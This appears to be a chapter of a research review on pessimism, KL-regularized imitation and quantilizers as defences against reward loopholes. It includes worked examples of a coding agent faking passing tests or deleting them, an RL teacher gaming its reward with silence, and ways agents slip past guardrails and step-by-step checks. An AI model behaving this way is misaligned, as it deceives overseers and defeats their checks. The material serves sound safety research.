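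A starting weight of 0.5 is also generous. If the true world took 100 bits to describe and had a weight of 2^−100, the 10-bit event would require a 1 − β of about 7.7 × 10^−36. Cohen and Hutter reply that designers could let the mentor act for the first N steps, then use the agent's beliefs at that point as its new starting weights. By then the evidence would have ruled out many alternatives to the true world, so the true world's weight, w(μ), could be quite large.

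The proof establishes slightly more than the theorem. Whichever event is considered, the agent fails only if the weight on the true world falls too far. If designers choose β for a 10-bit event, a single 1 per cent risk therefore covers all events with an equal or larger c_E together. The designers do not need to know what these events are, so nobody has to list the loopholes in advance.

But there cannot be many such events. The weights of all the models add up to 1, so if the true world has half the total, at most 1,024 reward-stopping worlds can each have 1/1,024 as much weight as the true world. Many of these worlds will involve trivial events. For example, "the agent's step count reaches one million" is a simple event that no action can avoid, so when it is about to happen, every policy has a worst case of 0. The agent asks the mentor, the mentor acts, and the reward continues, which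 rules out the model that predicted it would stop. The limited weight is therefore shared between loopholes and any number of harmless new events like this one.

Designers also cannot choose one β that works for every event a computer could recognize. The theorem shows only that, for any given event, some β is high enough. Limits on time and memory keep c_E above zero but don't give it a useful lower bound. To choose β sensibly, designers would have to guess how many bits it takes to describe the most complex event they need the agent to avoid.

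### Combinations of familiar actions

An event is a set of whole histories, so it can be a combination of steps that are each routine. For example, "the agent runs the build script after the tests have failed" may be unprecedented even if the agent has run the script hundreds of times and has seen tests fail on other occasions. In the corresponding μ_E, the reward ends when the script runs after a failure, and a year of ordinary builds gives no evidence against that. A loophole made of familiar steps is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem.

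The event doesn't need to match the loophole exactly either. A full definition of "hiding a fault" might take thousands of bits, since the program checking for it would have to work out what the software was supposed to do. "Runs the script after the tests have failed" has a much shorter description. An agent that avoids this broader event will also avoid the loophole.

Ordinary work can set a precedent for a broad event, after which the proof no longer covers it. Suppose the tests fail for the first time and the agent asks the programmer for help. She fixes the fault and runs the build script as usual. Running the script after a failure now has a precedent. To keep the agent away from the loophole, the designers must rely on a narrower event, such as "runs the script after the tests have failed, with no change to the program in between". If the broad event takes 10 bits to describe and the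 narrow one takes 20, a β that limited the risk of the first to 1 per cent gives a bound of about 10 for the second, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1.

The theorem thus supports a more precise version of the premise that loopholes are unfamiliar. The agent will probably not exploit a loophole if doing so would cause some unprecedented event that is simple enough for the chosen β. Whether most loopholes are like this depends on the world, so it can't be settled by a theorem about the agent. Loopholes that combine ordinary steps in intricate ways are the worst case, because the events that distinguish them take long descriptions.

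### Precedents and delays

The protection against E ends when E first happens. If the mentor causes E once and the reward continues, μ_E is ruled out, because it gave that observation a probability of zero. Commenting on Cohen and Hutter's design, Shah gave the example of a big red button that the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it. A programmer who once regenerated the tests over a fault, through carelessness or to meet a deadline, has set the same kind of precedent. The mentor-led steps that raise w(μ) also give the mentor chances to set bad precedents.

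The theorem still offers some protection after E has happened once, because "E happens for the second time" is also an event and takes only a few more bits to describe than the first time. This protection weakens as E recurs, because larger numbers take more bits to specify. Specifying the 300th time takes about eight bits more, so 1 − β must be about 256 times smaller.

Corollary 12, entitled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do", shows that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a computer can tell within the set limits which actions those are. The mentor's probability of taking the action must be exactly zero, so the corollary does not rule out regenerating the tests over a fault if the programmer acting as mentor would do so one time in a million. The coin-flip example also shows that the agent may take an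 action more often than its mentor does when that action earns more reward, so neither result rules out the agent doing regularly what the mentor does only rarely.

Delayed effects cause a different problem, because the theorem concerns actions that bring about E immediately. A shortcut might earn a reward of 1 per step but make E unavoidable 30 steps later, while honest work earns 0.6 per step indefinitely. In μ_E, the value of the shortcut is 1 − γ^30, where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. If γ is 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.96, so μ_E does not stop the agent from taking it. A more patient agent with a γ of 0.999 would value the shortcut at only 0.03 and reject it. At the thirtieth step, every action completes E and has a worst-case value of 0, so the impatient agent asks its mentor, who can no longer prevent E. The theorem still holds because the mentor formally chose the last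 action.

Michael Cohen acknowledged the difficulty in the forum post that explains Cohen and Hutter's design. He answered that "the agent takes an action which eventually causes E", with at least some given probability, is itself an event that happens immediately, so the theorem applies to it in the same way. But he added that this event may not belong to the same complexity class as E. A program can recognize that a test file has changed by checking the file, but to recognize that today's action will change the file next month, it has to predict a month of the world's behaviour.

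### Safe enough and still useful

In the forum post, Cohen expected that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and that with β high enough for safety it might never become particularly superhuman. He also thought that his intuitive argument about satisfied operators and a seized keyboard required less pessimism than the theorem would need to make the risk very small. This is plausible, because the satisfaction hypothesis is a serious contender for the truth and should have much more weight than a world where reward mysteriously stops. But the safety of an agent with the lower β would depend on the intuitive argument, not the proof.

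The paper's case for usefulness is informal. To predict how far a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor, Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99 per cent likely to be real. They answer, hesitantly, "very often", and expect the agent to exploit those patterns. But at this setting, the theorem's bound for the 10-bit event is about 20. Lowering it to 1 per cent requires a β of about 0.999995. The agent's advantage would then depend on how often people overlook patterns that are 99.9995 per cent likely to be real, which is surely less often. The argument for usefulness and the guarantee of safety are each reasonable, but they apply to agents with very different settings.

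Cohen and Hutter report that earlier researchers had designed learners that always planned for the worst possible outcome, and in 2003 Gaskett found by experiment that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. An agent that considers only its top models is less extreme, but it becomes more like those learners as β approaches 1.

Shah understood Cohen to be conceding that if β is high enough to be confident that the agent is safe, the agent might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Corollary 7 rules this out in the long run, since the probability of deferring goes to zero for every β below 1, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. If the agent needs a million years of supervision before it stops deferring, Shah is right in practice. He compared pessimism to impact measures, which face the same objection, and valued both as ways to give agents some good properties even if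 designers cannot take either method to its extreme.

A later forum post, *safety cases for pessimism*, argues that an agent too pessimistic to act would be a "graceful failure", an important advantage over designs that fail by acting badly. It also suggests making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest. The agent would be more useful because it could ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. But designers would have to know which questions matter and have examples to train on. If a loophole raised a question nobody had selected, the agent would be neutral about it, so the proposal gives up part of the theorem's appeal.

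### Computing something like it

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent in a world of any complexity, as they admit. Their algorithm for approximating it considers every possible history up to some horizon. In a very small world with two actions, three levels of reward and nothing else to observe, the agent must look 22 steps ahead if γ is 0.9 and it estimates values to within 0.1. There are 6^22 histories of that length, or about 1.3 × 10^17. The agent must also calculate the weights of enough models to identify the top set.

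Part of the difficulty is measuring uncertainty well. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), concludes that the pessimistic agent and a related one that imitates people both need more efficient methods of measuring it. Cohen developed one for Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a margin of uncertainty with each prediction. A naive method's running time grows with the cube of the number of data points, while his grows only slightly faster than the number itself. For 10,000 points, ignoring constant factors, the naive method takes a trillion operations and his takes about 130,000. However, predicting a quantity from data is a much smaller task than weighing hypotheses about the whole world.

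In his forum post on Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen proposed a shortcut for finding the worst case. An adversary would take the agent's plan and search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan turn out badly. *safety cases for pessimism* describes how one might train the agent and adversary together. The adversary learns a world-model that assigns the agent low rewards but still predicts the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best model available. The agent then practises inside that model. Designers make the agent more pessimistic by letting the adversary's model fit the data less closely, much as they would by raising β.

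With this arrangement, the agent can try unfamiliar actions in the adversary's world and learn to avoid them there, so they are no longer outside its training when it acts in the real world. A world in which reward stops after E would meet the adversary's objective very well, since it fits the data perfectly until E happens. But the adversary is a trained network with a limited search, and it may never find that world. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over, because it relies on μ_E being in the top set whether or not anyone has thought of it.

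Researchers have built similar agents in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded data without acting in the world. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) trained a model of the environment to predict the recorded transitions accurately while making the policy's value as low as possible. They alternated between improving the policy and making the model more pessimistic, and the resulting agent outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar success with a model that adapts to each change in the policy, tested on 12 simulated movement tasks with added noise and 3 tasks that involve controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

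These results are good evidence that an agent can train against an adversarial world-model and still perform well, but they are not evidence that it will avoid unprecedented events. A benchmark score measures how much reward a policy earns, and an agent could score well while causing unprecedented events that the benchmark does not record.

Another approach drops the weighted set of world-models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent whose score at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The scores multiply, so an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps. They first prove that in general any learner must either keep asking its mentor at a substantial rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then present a learner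 that avoids both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Over time this learner asks less and less often, and its total chance of catastrophe comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's.

Their learner decides when to ask by measuring distances between situations. It assumes that repeating the mentor's action from one situation in a similar one is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The loss in safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues need only assume that this holds under some description of situations, which the learner doesn't have to know. But the assumption excludes the most troublesome loopholes by stipulation. If yesterday's build was safe and today's would be disastrous, any description that satisfies the assumption must place the two days far apart, however alike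 they look.

Cohen has also applied pessimism directly to harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates, before an agent acts, how likely the action is to cause harm. They compare it to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten equally credible members put the risk of an action at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 60 per cent. The average is 6.9 per cent, but only the highest estimate is certain not to understate the risk. The guardrail therefore looks for a plausible theory under which the risk of harm is high, and rejects the action if that risk is too great.

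Unlike Theorem 11, this approach does not depend on whether an event has happened before. A build script that the agent has run every morning could still fail the check if a plausible theory predicted that running it today would cause harm. But the guardrail needs information about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing that information to future work. They also describe how an agent might get around the guardrail. If harm goes unrecorded in certain hard-to-reach states, the agent can aim for those states so that harm occurs without being recorded.

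## Staying close to human behaviour in new situations

The agents in the last section are cautious about the results of their actions. Designers can instead make an agent cautious about departing from what people would do. They start with a base policy, usually a model of human behaviour, and train the agent to earn reward while staying close to that policy. Developers of language models have made this approach far more common than planning for the worst case over world-models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a paper on training such models with human feedback, still treats it as the standard method.

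An agent that behaves almost exactly as people do should hardly ever exploit a loophole that people would never exploit. The method therefore relies on loopholes being unfamiliar in the sense that a human would be unlikely to use them.

### What the penalty measures

The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence. For an agent's policy π and a base policy ρ, it is

KL(π || ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), summed over the actions a.

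With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy takes an action one time in 1,000 and the agent always takes it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy would never take the action, the divergence is infinite even if the agent takes it only rarely. KL regularization either subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the agent's reward or caps the divergence.

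*GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, restates the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, in which the probability of an output x is proportional to ρ(x) exp(R(x)/λ). Here R is the proxy reward, the measured score that training raises, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the coding agent must choose between honest repair, with a proxy reward of 0.60, and running the build script, with a proxy reward of 0.90. If programmers would choose the two equally often, the agent runs the script about 20 times (e^3) as often as it repairs the program, so it runs the script 95 per cent of the time. If programmers would choose the script only a thousandth as often as repair, the agent runs it about 2 per cent of the time.

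Programmers run the build script every morning, so this penalty does little to stop the agent from running it today. It looks more promising against acts that no human would commit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that it can fail to prevent these acts too, and that this happens in new situations.

Cohen and colleagues do not blame the choice of KL divergence, which has an advantage over some alternatives. As long as it is finite, whatever is impossible under the base policy stays impossible. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move to turn one policy into another, does not guarantee this. A limit of 1 per cent would let the agent give a 1 per cent probability to something no human would do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the agent's reward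 become more probable, even if the base policy copies a trusted human perfectly.

### A base policy is only a model of people

Designers cannot regularize to the trusted humans themselves, only to a model trained to imitate them. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other, but KL divergence has no such property. Let τ be the trusted policy. Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues states that for any ε > 0, however small, it is possible that

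KL(π || ρ) ≤ ε and KL(τ || ρ) ≤ ε, but KL(π || τ) = ∞.

Suppose no programmer on the team would delete the tests, but the base policy gives this a probability of 0.5 per cent. The programmers' divergence from the base policy is only about 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmers.

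An agent that deletes the tests one time in 200 may be tolerable. But if deleting them earns reward, the agent has an incentive to do it more often. Going from 0.5 per cent of the time to every time requires a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3 nats, from the original behaviour.

### How a new event loosens the restraint

One might hope that enough training data would remove such errors. Cohen and colleagues examine an ideal imitator, ξ, which includes every policy that a computer program could carry out. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, and ξ updates the weights using observed human actions. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, formalizes reasoning that prefers simple explanations but rules out none prematurely.

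Theorem 1 concerns the moment when an unprecedented event E occurs. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any value v below the best the agent could achieve, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π || ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))] / log 2.

Here U is the agent's goal, h is the history so far, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to that history, and d is a small constant for some routine code. The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions. If the goal and the event are simple and the last term is small, an agent can pursue its goal almost without restraint while staying fairly close to the imitator.

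The proof pairs every program in the imitator's set with a twin that behaves exactly like the original until E happens, then switches to pursuing U. The twin needs Δ extra bits of code to recognize E, represent the goal and search for a good policy, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Because the two make identical predictions until E happens, observing human behaviour beforehand cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E occurs, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to people starting to maximize U.

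The imitator assigns nonzero probability to an agent starting to maximize U at that point. If Δ were only 30 bits, that probability would be about one in a billion, and behaving this way would use at most 21 nats, well below the theorem's looser bound of 43.

The twins resemble the reward-stopping world that makes Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious. That agent has a reason to avoid E because E might end all reward. An agent that only has to stay close to an imitator starts with the same open-minded uncertainty, but it can treat the corresponding possibility about people as permission, so unfamiliarity loosens the constraint on it.

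The event need not be dangerous or related to the loophole. It could simply be the step count reaching one million. Cohen and colleagues point out that if nothing is urgent, the agent can imitate people until some simple new event occurs and then use the KL budget it has saved. They add that this is possible even if the people in the training data would never behave that way.

More training data helps, because simple events gradually get used up and the next new one takes longer to describe. But this happens extraordinarily slowly. Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come at time t eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even log log t, which rises only from 4.3 at a million steps to 5.3 at a trillion (using base-2 logarithms), eventually outgrows it. This is because some very large numbers have very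 short descriptions, so there is always a future date with a simple description.

The theorem doesn't show that every KL limit fails. If the extra code took 200 bits, the twin's behaviour could add up to 139 nats of divergence, and a lifetime limit of 100 nats might rule it out. But a limit that looks strict at each step can be loose over a lifetime. A limit of 0.01 nats per step allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence instead of the divergence per token (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step).

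They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find a strategy that earns near-maximal reward, and that earning this much reward is itself a bad outcome, for instance because the only way to do it is to seize control of the reward. Without those assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent can do very well at its task.

A trained network's predictions may also be too certain in new situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that imitate experts at physical tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks' predictions became more certain away from the experts' demonstrations, when they should have become less certain. The KL penalty then kept the agent close to these predictions, which were often poor. This is nearly the opposite of the failure in Theorem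 1, and it suggests that the penalty may restrain some real agents too much in unfamiliar situations.

However, Rudner and colleagues treated the false certainty as a defect. They replaced the networks with Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The agents then learned much better because they were freer to depart from the imitator away from the data. Improving an imitator's estimates of its own uncertainty can thus make it more like the kind of imitator that Theorem 1 describes.

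### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model they described as nearly state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher's base policy was also Mixtral, without any further training. Each conversation was 256 tokens long.

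The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but couldn't find a good setting. The penalty either stopped restraining the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy or kept it from learning anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

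The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent could use some at the start to establish this pattern, then continue it using few more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not force the student into silence, but it used almost all of them trying and had moderate success.

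GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had undergone less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

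Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not weaken the effect. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, since more of each conversation came after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this behaviour was further from the training data than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that would otherwise happen in only one in e^10, or about 22,000, cases. They thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, although it stayed within 10 nats of the model trained on them.

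This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how common such conversations are. Web text might include blank templates with repeated speaker labels. If so, a run of empty replies would be less unusual in the data than a silent human teacher. The figure of one in 22,000 is also rough, because the 10-nat agents were silent only part of the time.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify one step of their argument, that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple because they are nearly optimal. In the experiment, silence happened to be both simple and rewarding. They also say that the model and training method were too weak to test the theory directly. The experiment also did not compare familiar situations with new ones, so it is good evidence that an agent can amplify a simple behaviour unlike a human's within a small budget, but weaker evidence that novelty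 makes this easier. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) repeats that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

Some later researchers have tried to build the protection into the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents did much better with a KL penalty when the proxy reward was ordinary, but better without it when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic.

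*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* keeps the penalty but replaces an uncertain reward r with −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)], which lies between the average reward and the worst case. If two equally credible reward models score a shortcut at 0.9 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1, the adjusted reward is 0.17. Like other forms of pessimism, both methods help only when the reward looks uncertain.

### Asking what a human might not do

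Cohen and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the KL constraint but changes the imitator. The new imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), is designed to underestimate the probability of every action. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of the most credible models of the human. The probability left over is the chance that it asks the human for help.

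Suppose the coding agent's imitator has three models of how programmers respond when a new kind of fault appears.

| | Weight | Repair the program | Report the fault | Delete the tests | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | – |
| Weighted average | – | 0.835 | 0.12 | 0.045 | – |
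| Lowest of A and B | – | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Lowest of A, B and C | – | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so an agent could delete the tests every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of log(1/0.045), or 3.1 nats. With either pessimistic imitator, no finite limit on KL divergence would allow this. But including Model C makes the imitator ask for help 90 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

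A setting called α decides which models count. A model is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model more credible than it. Here an α of 0.1 excludes Model C, and an α of 0.05 includes it. Let ν_α be the resulting imitator and μ the human's true policy. Theorem 4 states that for any budget b,

{π : KL(π || ν_α) ≤ b} ⊆ {π : KL(π || μ) ≤ b}.

If the true human model μ is among the models considered, a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the actual human. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, which can't exceed the true probability, so the policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the human. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

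The theorem holds only while μ stays among the models considered. To keep the risk of dropping μ below δ, designers must set α below δ times μ's initial weight. If that weight is 2^−100 and they accept a 1 per cent risk, α must be below about 8 × 10^−33. With α that small, the imitator has to consider some very far-fetched models, and every difference between the models' predictions is a reason to ask.

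Asking becomes less frequent over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of those cubes over all time is finite. The probability could therefore fall only slightly faster than the inverse cube root of the number of steps, in which case it would still be about 1 per cent after a million steps.

The imitator does better in their toy example, where it learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. It had about half a million models of the human agent and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or roughly once in every 25 client requests, and no client ever left. However, all the models had the same simple structure, and the true policy was among them.

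According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator at a realistic scale. Training several networks and taking the lowest of their probabilities might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Even an ideal version would sometimes have to stop and ask. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour may also limit how far it can surpass people, and they expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

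A related method already runs on real generative models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models without knowing which are safe. Their algorithm draws a candidate answer from one model chosen at random. It averages the s smallest probabilities that the models give this answer, divides by the average across all the models, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains.

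Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If R is 10 and two models each have a one-in-a-million risk, the overall risk is at most one in 100,000, even if a third model is malicious. The main limitation is that harmless language models may agree so little on exact wording that the algorithm often abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it always has some chance of eventually giving a usable answer, though that answer may be risky.

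Requiring agreement among models doesn't help when they all assign high probability to an action that exploits the loophole. If every credible model of the programmers predicts that they would run the build script this morning, even the lowest estimate of that probability is high, and neither Theorem 4 nor consensus sampling gives the agent a reason to stop.

### How rare an exploit has to be

Quantilizers make this dependence on human behaviour easy to calculate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the human actions in a base distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, following the base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best action that any of them might take. MIRI announced the work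 in *New paper* (2015), hoping that a quantilizer would be less likely to adopt a strategy that is bizarre by the standards of the base distribution, such as reducing cancer by increasing some other fatal disease.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the central bound. If people take action a with probability D(a), a quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. The table applies this bound to three exploits.

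| How often people would use the exploit | Highest probability with q = 0.01 | Smallest q that keeps it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One time in a million | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% of the time | 50% | 0.5 |
| 40% of the time | 100% | None |

The first exploit remains rare even if the agent optimizes quite hard. To keep the second to 1 per cent, the agent has to choose from the better half of human behaviour, which is hardly optimizing at all. No setting works for the third, since even an agent that only imitated people would use it 40 per cent of the time. The claim that loopholes are unfamiliar therefore becomes a claim about frequency, because a quantilizer can be both safe and useful only if people use exploits much less often than they do the things that make it useful.

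A quantilizer is stricter than a KL limit of comparable size. With q at 0.01, its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent with a KL limit of 4.6 nats could use the one-in-a-million exploit about 38 per cent of the time, because the limit applies to an average over its actions. The quantilizer limits each action separately, so it would use the exploit at most 0.01 per cent of the time.

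The bound also covers harms that nobody wrote into the goal. If human behaviour has an expected hidden harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 has an expected hidden harm of at most 0.1. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilization optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. But Carey shows that the guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits. Otherwise, large benefits could cancel large harms in the human average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions.

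Carey compared quantilizers with imitators and ordinary reinforcement learners in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward. The ordinary learners scored well on the proxy but badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. The quantilizers clearly beat the imitators in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game in which the guarantee should have applied. But Carey's quantilizers only approximated an ideal quantilizer, using a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer in practice is an open problem.

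Repeated choices weaken the protection. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of five steps with q set to 0.1, a particular sequence of five actions can be up to 100,000 times as likely as it is among people. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of states. Designers would still need a trustworthy base distribution. If they use an ordinary imitator that gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something no human would do, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 can do it as often as one time in 100.

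The relevant rate is how often people would use an exploit in the agent's present situation, which may be much higher than their overall rate. Programmers might fake a passing test in one of every million builds overall, but in one of every 200 when a deadline has arrived and honest attempts to fix the code have failed. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could fake the test half the time in that situation.

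## Loopholes built from familiar steps

A limit on individual actions, like a quantilizer's, can block a loophole only if the loophole includes at least one unusual action, and some loopholes include none. An agent could take a series of actions that are each common and approved in their context, but that together defeat a safeguard's purpose without triggering it. The agent would have plenty of experience with each action, and only the combination, or the purpose behind it, would be wrong.

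Such a sequence is a counterexample to the claim that loopholes consist of unfamiliar actions. It may not refute the broader claim that loopholes are unfamiliar, because the combination of actions may still be new. But defenders of the broader claim then have to explain how an agent or a monitor could recognize dangerous new combinations without objecting to many harmless ones.

### Why a step-by-step check passes them

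The coding agent's loophole fits this description. Its program fails the tests, so it runs the build script, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Suppose a check blocks any action that programmers would take less than 5 per cent of the time at that point. If programmers run the script after 30 per cent of test runs, test 90 per cent of builds and report 95 per cent of passing results, the check allows all three steps, because each is at least six times as common as the 5 per cent minimum.

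A check strict enough to stop the script would also stop everything else that programmers do less than 30 per cent of the time, including a lot of honest work. Asking the programmer to approve each step would not help much either. The evidence of cheating is that the tests failed and then passed without anyone changing the program, and no single request shows her all of that.

Testing software one feature at a time has a similar weakness. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user might. Every leading agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones.

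Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking. Some of the gap may be due to ordinary incompetence, since smaller models had larger gaps and making features work together is harder than making each one work alone. Either way, success on the separate parts was poor evidence that the whole program worked.

### Small changes in behaviour, large changes in situation

Familiar actions can also lead an agent into very unfamiliar states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, where an agent controls the insulin dose. The true reward measured the patient's health, but the proxy reward put more weight on saving money on insulin. The agent learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each choice looked much like the base policy's, but the patient's glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy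 range.

Suppose a controller repeatedly chooses between a slightly high dose and a slightly low one. The base policy picks each half the time, and the agent picks the low dose 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence between them is only 0.005 nats per decision. After 10,000 decisions, the base policy has typically given about 100 more of one dose than the other, while the agent has given about 1,000 more low doses than high ones. A penalty on the average divergence per decision stays at 0.005 however long this continues.

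Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing differences in the situations an agent visits. They use the occupancy measure, which is the share of its time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}].

They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalizes rare situations much more heavily. If the base policy spends a thousandth of its time in a situation and the agent spends half its time there, the KL divergence is about 2.8 nats but the χ² divergence is about 249.

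Their main theorem gives a guarantee for any proxy reward that has a correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. If the agent never enters a situation or takes an action there that the base policy never would, its improvement in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

with each improvement measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. An agent that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations with a χ² divergence of 1 must raise the true reward by at least 0.375. If it raises the proxy by 1.1 with a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.125, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

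No similar guarantee is possible for penalties on actions alone. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any such penalty, there is some environment where an agent improves its penalized score while doing worse than the base policy on the true reward. The proof doesn't establish that these penalties usually fail, so the table gives the true reward from their experiments in four simulated environments. Higher (or less negative) values are better. Both penalties use χ² divergence, and each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength.

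| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

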